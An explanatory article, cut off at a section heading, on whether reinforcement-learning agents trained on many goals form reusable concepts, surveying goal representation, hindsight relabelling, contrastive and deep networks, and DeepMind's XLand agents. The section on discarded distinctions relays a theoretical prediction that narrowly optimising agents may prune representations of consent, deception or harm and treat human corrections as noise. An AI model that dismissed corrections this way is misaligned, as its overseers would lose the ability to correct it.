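# Do reinforcement learning agents trained on many goals acquire concepts they can reuse for new goals?

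## What would it mean for an agent to acquire a concept for a new goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that depends on what happens in the environment where the agent acts. Early successes were mostly agents trained for a single goal, such as winning at Go. Researchers now also train single agents on thousands or millions of goals, and it is an open question whether this training teaches an agent concepts it can reuse for new goals.

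A robot that fetches objects around a house receives an *observation* from its camera and joint sensors several times a second, and responds with an *action*, such as turning a wheel or closing its gripper. It receives a reward of 1 when it puts the right object into its owner's hand, and 0 the rest of the time. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. At first the policy produces more or less random movements. Training adjusts the network so that movements that tend to precede a reward become more likely.

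Because the reward comes only at the end of a long chain of movements, many methods also train a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its present situation onward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, a reward of 1 that is $k$ steps ahead is worth $\gamma^k$ now. The value function is higher for a robot already holding the mug than for one in front of an empty shelf, although neither has earned any reward yet, so training can credit the steps in between.

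If this robot has been rewarded only for red mugs so far, it has no way to take in a request for a blue ball. The usual remedy is to give the network a description of the goal along with the observation. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, write such a *goal-conditioned agent* as a function $\kappa : \mathbf{H}_t \times \mathbf{G} \to \Delta(\mathbf{A})$. The function takes the history of observations and actions up to time $t$ and a goal from the set $\mathbf{G}$, and returns a probability for each action. The reward function also takes the goal as an input, so delivering a red mug earns 1 under one request and 0 under another.

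Suppose the robot's makers train it on requests for fifty objects and keep one request back, called a *held-out goal*. In a *zero-shot* test, they give the robot the new request without training it any further. They can also train it on the new request, which is called *fine-tuning*, and then the number of extra trials it needs matters as much as its final score. If it needs fewer trials than an untrained network, it has presumably kept something useful from its earlier training, but not if it needs just as many.

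Interest in this question comes partly from a dispute about what artificial agents could want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting grains of sand. He allowed some exceptions, such as complex motivations that need memory, and said that a logically possible agent may still be hard to build. A critic writing in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, objects in *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* that an agent can hold a goal internally only if its model of the world can express it. A worm with 302 neurons avoids heat and cold, but it has no model of a job and so cannot want one. The critic argues that more intelligence does not entirely remove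 the problem, because an agent smaller than its world has to compress that world, and some concepts will not fit. Jessica Taylor (2024) makes a related point in *The Obliqueness Thesis* about an agent's *ontology*, the whole set of concepts in which it represents its world and its goals. Smarter agents revise their ontologies, and a goal stated in the old one may have no clean translation into the new. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already limited the thesis to the claim that at least one possible agent exists for each tractable goal, which does not require every architecture to be able to hold every goal. This version is consistent with the worm example, but it concedes most of the critic's point, since we can infer very little from it about which goals a particular trained network can take up.

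### How to represent a goal

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the linguistic distinction between an expression's form and its meaning. A goal's form might be a number, a sentence or a piece of code. In their account for reinforcement learning, its meaning is a ranking of policies, or ways of behaving, from better to worse. Two forms can have much the same meaning and still differ in use. For example, "cook at home more" and "eat out less" recommend similar behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from the first.

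The simplest way to specify a goal is to assign a reward to each situation. A goal can also be a *predicate*, a statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the mug is in the owner's hand". Temporal logic adds order, which allows goals such as "first the mug, then the ball, and never enter the nursery". A program is more flexible still, and could reward the robot for every third mug.

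These forms differ in what they can express. A Markov reward depends only on the most recent situation, and Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that no reward of this type can express certain sets of acceptable policies. Suppose the robot passes two tables on each trip, and its owner will accept left-left or right-right but not a mixture. Let the reward be $a_L$ or $a_R$ at the first table and $b_L$ or $b_R$ at the second, with any discount already included. The acceptable routes total $a_L + b_L$ and $a_R + b_R$, and the unacceptable ones total $a_L + b_R$ and $a_R + b_L$. Each pair has the same sum, so the two acceptable routes cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. They can if the robot's state records which side it took at the first table, because the reward at the second table can then depend on that choice. The goals a designer can specify through reward therefore depend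 partly on what the state records.

Goals can also be combined more easily than behaviours. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can adopt both as a joint goal, and will then train more gradually. Abel and Ho show why combining behaviours is harder with the example of a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the same big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the best routes for these two goals, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route. So an agent that has learned many good behaviours may still do poorly at a new goal that only joins two old ones.

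### Open-ended learning

In *open-ended learning*, new tasks or goals keep appearing, with no fixed final task. Sigaud and colleagues complain that many papers use the term but very few define it. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any given moment, it will at some later moment generate something new from that observer's perspective. A goal-conditioned problem is open-ended when its goals come from such a process.

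This is a weak requirement, as they acknowledge. Counting to ever larger numbers meets it, at least for an undemanding observer, and so does travelling at ever higher speeds that approach a maximum. They therefore separate first-order problems, where every goal comes from one goal space, from second-order problems, where new goal spaces also keep appearing. If the robot's goal space consists of objects and destinations, adding more objects and rooms is first-order. A request that also specifies how quietly to fetch the mug needs a new goal space, because the old one has no dimension for noise. Second-order problems are much closer to the question of new concepts, although the new spaces can still be trivial variations on the old ones.

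Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a requirement that the observer be able to learn from what the system produces. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after studying the first $t$. Their two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Freeze the observer's model at any point, and something harder to predict is still to come.
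- Learnability: whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. A longer history makes the same product easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty criterion, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the learnability criterion. Whether a system meets these criteria also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, a mouse cannot learn from them, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge finds nothing new in them.

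An agent can also stop being open-ended in this sense. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained in the XLand family of simulated worlds, as open-ended for only about a month of training. After that the novelty levelled off, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their formal definition but applies the term "open-ended AI" more broadly, to a continuum of systems that includes language models with added memory.

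Both definitions concern what an observer sees a system produce. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it does not require the agent to get better at anything. A robot could keep surprising its observers for years by learning ten thousand separate routines that share nothing. Open-ended training supplies new goals and may well favour agents that reuse what they have learned, but researchers have to look inside a given agent to check whether it does.

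### Three tests for a concept

A *concept* in an agent is an internal distinction that an investigator can read from the agent's state, that affects the agent's actions, and that serves more than one goal. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used a similar definition to search for unfamiliar chess ideas in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains no irrelevant information. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The paper checks concepts for transfer, meaning that a concept should help another agent with a task. For a single agent with many goals, the natural counterpart is transfer from one goal to another.

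To test whether a distinction is readable, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity, for instance, whether the robot is facing a mug. The probe has to be simple because the camera image already contains the answer, and a powerful enough classifier could work it out from almost any faithful copy of the image. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts lie along straight directions in the network's activity, an assumption that has worked surprisingly often, and they accept that they will miss any concept represented in a more complicated way.

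Researchers may be able to read a distinction from an agent's internal activity even if the agent doesn't use it. In the second test, they therefore push that activity from its "mug" pattern toward its "ball" pattern and see whether the gripper goes somewhere else. This is harder than it sounds, and Schut and colleagues describe causal links between concepts and a model's predictions as a topic of ongoing research.

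The third test is whether the agent uses the same distinction when it pursues a different goal. Say the robot can fetch mugs and steer around mugs on the floor. If one internal distinction supports both skills, tampering with it should disturb both. If tampering disturbs only the fetching, the robot has probably learned "mug" twice and may have to learn it again for a third goal that involves mugs.

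Success at a task does not by itself satisfy any of these tests. If the red mug stood at the left end of the shelf throughout training, a robot could get a perfect score by driving to the left end and closing its gripper, without representing red or mug. The score does not measure what the network represents or what its actions depend on, and it covers only one goal. This is a practical concern because, as Schut and colleagues note, reinforcement learners sometimes pick up spurious correlations. Success on a held-out goal is better evidence, but how much better depends on the goal. The same robot would also succeed when asked for a green mug if that mug stood at the left end of the shelf. Failure is ambiguous too, because a robot can recognise a mug and still drop it.

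### Four kinds of new goal

How much a new goal requires of an agent depends on how the goal relates to what the agent already represents. Suppose the fetching robot has trained on red mugs, blue balls and a few dozen other coloured objects, and passes all three tests for the colours and shapes.

A request for a blue mug, which the robot has never received, is then a *new combination*, meaning a goal built wholly from concepts the agent already uses. This is the easiest kind of new goal, but the robot can still fail, because it has to combine the two concepts correctly. It might instead blend old behaviours, as the rat did when it took an averaged route.

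Now suppose that training also required the network to predict its next camera image. To do that well, it has to keep track of where the sunlight falls, which no request has ever depended on. "Fetch the mug that is standing in the sun" depends on an *unused distinction*, one that the representation contains but that no earlier goal required. A probe would find this distinction, but training has not connected it to the goal input, so a zero-shot attempt may well fail. Fine-tuning should be quick because it only needs to add that connection.

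The camera also registers a small chip in the rim of one mug. A network that earns its reward by colour and shape can throw that detail away in its first few layers, and a request for the chipped mug then depends on a *discarded distinction*. Discarding details is often sensible. Sigaud and colleagues relay the argument that a task gets easier once the agent ignores whatever is irrelevant to it, and Abel and Ho point out that a driver's mental map can omit the bike paths without changing any route, though the omission matters if the driver later wants to cycle. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to agents that optimise a narrow measure of success and, in doing so, prune the internal dimensions they would need to represent consent, deception or harm. Such agents would then treat human corrections about those matters as noise or isolated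 exceptions. This is a prediction from a theoretical framework, which the paper does not claim to have validated on deployed systems. If it is right, the agent would have to learn the distinction again from its raw observations, and its earlier learning might make that harder.

Finally, suppose a shelf holds two identical sealed flasks, one hot and one cold, and we ask a robot with no temperature sensor for the hot one. This is an *unobservable distinction*, meaning that the goal depends on a property the agent's sensors do not detect. More training on the same images will not help. The robot needs either another sensor or an action that makes the difference visible, such as standing each flask on a mat that changes colour with heat.

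The same request can fall under different kinds for different agents. For a robot that has already sorted damaged crockery by type, "the chipped mug" would be a new combination. Behaviour doesn't always show which kind a goal belongs to. A robot that brings back the wrong mug may have discarded information about the chip, or may have kept it but never had a use for it. Researchers need a probe to tell which, or at least a count of how many more trials the robot takes to bring the right mug.

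## How does one network learn to pursue many goals?

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced a collection of value functions, one per goal, with a single network, $V(s,g)$, that takes both the situation $s$ and the goal $g$ as inputs. If the fetching robot had a separate value function for each of fifty objects, each function would have to learn that the hallway leads to the kitchen, and none would help with a fifty-first object.

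### Sharing a value function between goals

In most of the tests, the goal was a state, such as a square in a maze, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for entering it. Because of discounting, $V(s,g)$ falls with the number of steps from $s$ to $g$. Two neighbouring squares are almost equally far from everywhere else, so what the network learns about reaching one is nearly right for the other. This works best if the description of the goals shows which ones are similar, as coordinates do. If the goals have arbitrary labels, the network has to learn which ones are similar from the values.

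Schaul and colleagues found that training went faster in two stages. They laid out the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and looked for a short list of numbers for each row, $\phi(s)$, and for each column, $\psi(g)$, such that

$$V(s,g) \approx \phi(s)^\top \psi(g).$$

They then trained one network to produce $\phi(s)$ from a description of the state and another to produce $\psi(g)$ from a description of the goal. These lists of numbers are called embeddings. In a maze of four rooms, three numbers per state gave a recognisable reconstruction of the table. One number appeared to separate the corners from the inside of the rooms, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in, though nobody had specified the rooms to the algorithm. This room encoding comes close to a concept, since an investigator can read it from the embedding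 and the values for every goal depend on it. The missing evidence is a test of whether changing the "room" numbers makes the agent head somewhere else.

Tests on held-out goals gave mixed results. A network trained with a random half of the squares in a small maze as goals produced useful value estimates for the other half. In a harder test, with all the training goals in three of the four rooms and all the test goals in the fourth, the policy scored 24% on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100%. The network had experienced the fourth room as a location, but training had never required it to distinguish that room as a goal, so a weak score without further training is about what one would expect. In another maze, fine-tuning a network that had already learned some goals took about 1,000 samples to do well on new ones, against 100,000 for an untrained network.

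In these maze tests, the researchers mostly supplied the correct values. An agent that learns from reward has to find these values by trial and error, and it may never reach its goal.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of $n$ switches. Each action flips one switch, and the goal is a particular pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips switches at random will practically never reach the goal. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 switches. The paper's method stores each attempt a second time under a goal that the attempt did achieve. With this change, the same algorithm easily solved the task with 50 switches.

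Say a robot arm has to push a box 20 cm to the right, from (0, 0) to (20, 0). The reward is −1 after any step that leaves the box more than 7 cm from the goal, and 0 otherwise. The arm takes three steps and the box ends up at (12, 9), about 12 cm from the goal.

| Move | Box afterwards (cm) | Reward, goal (20, 0) | Reward, goal (12, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the box | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
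| Gentle push | (6, 4) | −1 | −1 |
| Harder push | (12, 9) | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, every move earned −1, just as if the arm had done nothing. The algorithm stores these three moves with that goal, then stores them again with the goal changed to (12, 9), where the box stopped, and recalculates the rewards. The last push now counts as a success, so the value function learns that it was a good push for reaching (12, 9), and further updates pass some of the credit back to the earlier moves. After many such failures, the network has been trained on successful pushes to positions all over the table, and it can estimate what to do for (20, 0) from nearby positions.

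The relabelled record is still accurate because the goal affected the arm's moves but not how the box slid in response. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm could not solve any of the three tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. It did best when each move was paired with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, and less well with positions picked at random from all of training. Training on many goals also made the arm learn faster when only one of them mattered, which suggests that the goals share something useful. The researchers then moved the lifting policy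 to a physical robot without fine-tuning. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it in simulation with noise added to its observations.

Relabelling requires the designer to supply a predicate that tests whether a state satisfies a goal and a function that maps each state to a goal it satisfies. Both are trivial to write when the goals are box positions. For a goal like "the mug is standing in the sun", someone would first have to write a program that recognises sunlight on a mug.

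### Embeddings that predict the future

In the methods so far, the agent learns from a reward. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn a value function without a reward, by learning to tell which states tend to follow which actions.

Training takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ from a recorded run and pairs them with two other states. The positive example, $s_f^+$, is a state that came later in the same run, with nearby states more likely to be picked than distant ones. The negative example, $s_f^-$, is a future state from a random point in the recordings. One network turns the state and action into an embedding $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the candidate future state into $\psi(s_f)$. Their similarity is $f(s,a,s_f) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$, and training maximises

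$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^+)\big) + \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s_f^-))\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards high similarity for the true future, and the second rewards low similarity for the random one.

This is a guessing game in which the network has to say whether a given state really came from the future of $s$ and $a$. If the game uses equal numbers of true and random futures, the best possible guess is

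$$\sigma(f^*) = \frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f \mid s,a) + p(s_f)}, \quad\text{so}\quad f^*(s,a,s_f) = \log\frac{p(s_f \mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}.$$

The similarity therefore has to measure how much more likely a future state becomes once the agent takes this action. Suppose the robot is at the kitchen table in 2% of all recorded futures, 8% of those that follow a left turn and 1% of those that follow a right turn. The ideal similarity $f^*$ to "at the kitchen table" is then $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ for left and $\log 0.5 \approx -0.7$ for right, so a robot trying to reach the table should turn left. The 2% is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, apart from this constant factor, the exponential of $f^*$ equals the value of the action for a reward given for reaching $s_f$. This value assumes that the agent goes on to follow the average behaviour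 in the recordings, where it pursued many different goals, so it has to keep collecting new runs and retraining to improve.

The formula implies that an ideal embedding would keep some details no goal has ever required. For example, if a chip in a mug lasts through a run and other runs have different mugs, the chip helps match a later image to the right run. This kind of training could therefore keep some distinctions that would otherwise be discarded, even though no goal has used them. How far this happens in practice is uncertain, because a real embedding has limited capacity and the loss favours the details that best predict the future, whether or not a later goal needs them.

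In the experiments, only contrastive learning solved the hardest task from state measurements, which was to move an object from one bin to another with a robot arm. From camera images, contrastive learning succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the competing methods made no progress on either.

### What deeper networks add

Networks for this kind of problem usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. They used a version of the loss in which the network picks the true future state out of a batch, and they added shortcut connections and normalisation to keep such deep networks trainable. Their ten simulated tasks involved a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They scored each agent by the number of time steps, out of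 1,000, that it or its object spent near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The biggest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost never succeeded, so the absolute scores are more informative. Scores often jumped when the network reached a particular depth. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself toward the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall. In the Humanoid U-Maze, performance was still rising at 1,024 layers.

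Wang and colleagues also compared the values the networks had learned in a maze where the ant must first walk away from its goal. The 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridors. To test whether deep networks just gather better data, they had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better when the collector was also deep, but both learners did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth helped both with exploring and with learning from the data that exploration produced.

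They tested generalisation in a U-shaped maze, with start and goal positions further apart than the 3-unit maximum used in training. A 4-layer network reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. A 16-layer network had moderate success, and a 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest goal, at the far end of the maze's 6-unit span. The deeper agents had combined short trips into longer ones they had never made in training.

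Later work suggests that depth is only one way to get these gains. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network with rearranged connections between its layers matched or beat one four times deeper. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports that a 2-layer network whose embeddings described sequences of three actions, instead of single actions, was comparable to a 16-layer one on Ant Hardest Maze. Depth did little to help agents that learned from fixed recordings. In two of the three environments that Wang and colleagues tested this way, performance fell sharply between 4 and 64 layers.

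### Joining separate experiences

The U-shaped maze is an example of stitching. An agent has seen how to get from A to B and, on another occasion, from B to C, and now has to get from A to C. Researchers usually explain how it can do this with temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. If B is valuable for reaching C, states that lead to B become valuable too, even when no single run went from A to C. Monte Carlo methods, including the contrastive one above, learn only from what followed in the same run, so in theory they should not be able to stitch.

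*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation in a small grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In one setting, the agent was trained to move all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite one. With a single box, a temporal-difference learner was nearly perfect in the test, while the Monte Carlo methods did far worse than in training. The temporal-difference learner also got worse as the number of boxes grew, and its success rate fell to 0% with four. One cause was that the agent sometimes carried a box across the diagonal too early. This left the boxes spread over the grid in an arrangement it had never seen, and it didn't recover.

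In the other setting, some boxes already stood on their targets during training, and in the test none did. The agent could now solve the test without leaving familiar arrangements. Most methods did well, including Monte Carlo ones. The contrastive agent did well with four boxes even though training had required it to move only three. Enlarging the value network narrowed the gap between training and test more than switching between the two kinds of learning did. The grid is very simple, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the collapse at four boxes in the earlier setting more striking. There, the agent failed on a new combination of boxes and quarters, although it had handled each box and each quarter before.

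Results on OGBench, a benchmark where agents learn to reach goals from fixed recordings, have improved quickly in 2026. Some of its datasets contain only short fragments, none of which reaches the test goal. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) extends relabelling to outcomes that never happened. It trains a model to predict distant future states by temporal-difference learning, so its predictions can cross from one fragment to another where the two meet. It then uses these predicted states as goals for a policy that imitates the recorded actions. Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation, from 29% to 56% on tasks with image observations, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation.

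Long routes cause a further difficulty, because the value of a distant goal depends on many shorter estimates that may still be wrong. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use the fact that values multiply along a recorded route. If $w$ lies on the route from $s$ to $g$, then

$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\cdot V(w,g).$$

One method repeatedly halves a route and learns the shortest pieces first. A route of 1,024 steps therefore needs about 10 levels of estimates, each built on the previous one, while standard updates may need about 1,000. A second training objective joins pieces from different recordings to find shorter routes. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the method scored 64 on average, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

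Methods that split a task into subgoals do especially well with short fragments. In *MSPR* (2026), HIQL, an established method of this type, averaged 87 on the fragment datasets with state observations and 57 on those with images, compared with 61 and 49 for the best method without subgoals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a subgoal planner that beats most methods without subgoals but trails HIQL on some ant and humanoid mazes.

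The difficulty of a new combination also depends on the physics. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models, learned predictors of what will happen next, on goals that differed from those in their training demonstrations. Their predictions often carried over for movement through free space but were much less reliable for contact between objects, even when the models received exact physical measurements instead of images.

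### Goals chosen in advance

Nearly all these experiments define a goal as a state, or as a point in a space that the designers chose before training. The goal was usually a square in a maze for Schaul and colleagues, and it was a position in three dimensions for Andrychowicz and colleagues. Jeon and Lee allow any state to be a goal. Schaul and colleagues deliberately did not address where goals come from, a question that has to be answered for agents that choose their own goals.

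This choice limits what the tests can show. In the box-carrying grid, the starting arrangements and the target arrangements had all appeared in training, and only the pairing was new. The long trips in the U-shaped maze were likewise new pairings of a start and a destination. Most of the evidence therefore concerns new combinations, which agents can often handle, though less reliably as the number of objects grows. One of the few tests that went beyond new combinations was the fourth room, where the score was 24%.

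Many ordinary requests don't specify a state to reach. For example, an agent told to "go to the kitchen and come back" ends where it started. Successor features and forward-backward representations are attempts to handle a wider range of rewards with one set of learned quantities.

Even a goal that describes a single moment can fall outside the chosen goal space. The robot arm's simulator tracked the box's rotation, but each goal was only a position, and the policy's inputs left rotation out. If asked to turn the box on its side, the policy could not have detected whether it had succeeded, however many positions it had learned to reach.

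## What did the XLand agents do with goals they had never been given?

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents on hundreds of thousands of games whose goals were logical formulas rather than just places or positions. They then tested the agents on games with formulas that had never come up in training.

The games took place in XLand, a simulated 3D world with two or three players. Each player saw the world through a small first-person camera image, could pick up objects with a beam, and carried one of two gadgets. One froze an object in place for five seconds. The other removed an object or a player for three seconds and then returned it to its starting position. An episode lasted 900 time steps, about two minutes, and a player earned a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal was true. The agent knew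 its own goal but not the other players' goals. Its policy never received the reward as an input, so it had to work out from the images whether it had succeeded.

### How to write a goal in XLand

Goals in XLand are built from predicates that use four relations: near, on, see and hold. "Near" means within one metre (a player is 1.65 metres tall), and "on" means touching a floor of a given colour. Objects are black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids or slabs. Stooke and colleagues defined 212 predicates relating objects, floors and players, and a goal can use any predicate or its negation. None of the 212 involves slabs, although the worlds contain them.

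"And" joins predicates into an option, and "or" joins options into a goal. One example from the paper has two options: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Call the four predicates $\phi_1$ (I hold the purple sphere), $\phi_2$ (I am near the yellow sphere), $\phi_3$ (I see the opponent) and $\phi_4$ (the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere). Each is 1 when true and 0 when false. An option is true only if all its predicates are, so its value is their minimum. The goal needs only one true option, so the reward is the maximum:

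$$r = \max\big[\min(\phi_1,\phi_2),\ \min(\phi_2,\phi_3,\phi_4)\big].$$

| What happens | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ | $\phi_4$ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the purple sphere, far from everything else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent carries it to the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent drops it, and the opponent comes into view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
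| Opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Familiar games fit this format. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". A goal can have up to three options of up to three predicates each, which allows more than $10^{18}$ different goals. But goals can depend only on the present moment, so they can't specify the purple sphere first and the yellow one afterwards. They also can't pick out the largest sphere, because no predicate depends on size, although the objects vary in size.

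### A network that values each option

The agent's network has a recurrent memory, which it updates at each step to summarize what the agent has seen so far. This memory takes in the camera images, the forces on the agent's hand and its last action, but not the goal. A small classifier then uses the memory to predict whether each predicate in the current goal is true. During training the simulator supplies the right answers, so the network learns from these as well as from its reward.

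The last main component, a goal-attention module, uses the goal and the classifier's predictions to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, and estimates a value each time. An agent can always pursue one option and ignore the rest, so under the best possible policy the whole goal must be worth at least as much as its best option. If the module estimates 300 for the whole goal, 250 for one option and 420 for another, the 300 must be too low. The module then shifts toward the internal state it computed for the 420 option, and training pushes the estimate for the whole goal upward. In the trained agent, the whole-goal estimate was at least as high as every option's estimate about 90% of the time.

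In one test, an agent with three options set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Its value estimate for another option, putting the pyramid next to a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead. This is deliberation only in a limited sense, because the designers had built in a separate estimate for each option.

The researchers also supplied the predicates, both in the goal description and in the classifier's labels. The goal description lists each object's colour and shape separately, so the agent did not have to discover that a purple sphere and a purple cube have something in common. It did have to learn what purple looks like, how to tell from a camera image that two objects are within a metre of each other, and how to bring that about. Learning this from pixels is a substantial achievement, but training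 could not add new predicates to those used to describe the agent's goals.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A beginner agent learns nothing from most randomly generated tasks, because it either never earns a reward or earns one whatever it does. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the agent and a random policy each play ten trial episodes of every candidate task. A task entered training only if the random policy did badly and the agent usually beat it but rarely scored very high. One illustrative setting rejects any task on which random actions earn 5 points out of a possible 900.

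The thresholds for "high" and "badly" also changed during training. A population of agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds. Periodically, a copy of a better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaced a worse one. In the later stages, an agent counted as better if it did at least as well as the other at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of performance across many tasks, so excelling at a few games and failing the rest was not enough.

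This process ran five times. Each new generation started with fresh networks and spent its first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for making its goal true, another for making it false again, and so on. This encouraged it to move things about. Under the ordinary reward, which the last three generations used, an agent that cannot see its score has a reason to leave things alone, since any change might turn a satisfied goal into an unsatisfied one. In the final generation, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps.

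The choice of tasks mattered more than the design of the network. When the researchers removed the task filter, the score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%. Removing the population method lowered it by about 20%, and replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one lowered it by a further 30% or so. Early in training, agents without the filter and without the alternating reward learned nothing useful.

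### Results on held-out goals

The main test combined 1,678 pairs of a game and a world with seven kinds of co-player, for 11,746 tasks. The training generator rejected the test worlds and any game that matched a test game, even if the two games matched only after a consistent recolouring of the objects. This meant an agent could not pass by learning a game with yellow spheres and then playing it with purple ones. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept those out of training too.

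Without further training, the final agents earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the other tasks and concluded that no human could do them either. Nearly all of them required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

An agent counts as earning "some reward" even if it is rewarded on only one step out of 900, which can happen by luck. A stricter measure compares the agent's score with the best that any mixture of the trained agents could achieve on the same goal. By that measure, the final agent's median score was 112%, and its score at the 10th percentile was 82%. After two generations, the agents already earned some reward in 91% of tasks, but their 10th percentile was only 23%, so most of the later improvement was in how well they did on tasks where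 they could already score. Because this measure compares DeepMind's agents with one another, it gives little indication of how close they came to perfect play. On the hand-written tasks, where the maximum score is 900, the final agent averaged 585.

Hide and seek provides some evidence that learning one goal helped with others. The researchers saved 13 snapshots of the final generation during training and had every pair play the game in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, although the game was never part of training. Much of the improvement presumably came from training tasks in which the agents had to see another player who was busy with something else.

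The agents also coped when their goal changed in the middle of an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks with a single predicate, an agent pursued one goal for 450 steps and then received another for the next 900. It scored almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory the researchers wiped when the goal changed. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to the agent's design, in which the memory receives no information about the goal, so little about the old goal remains to interfere with the new one. However, the 450 steps already spent in the same world gave the agent no visible advantage over one with a blank memory.

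### Ramps, chasms and followers

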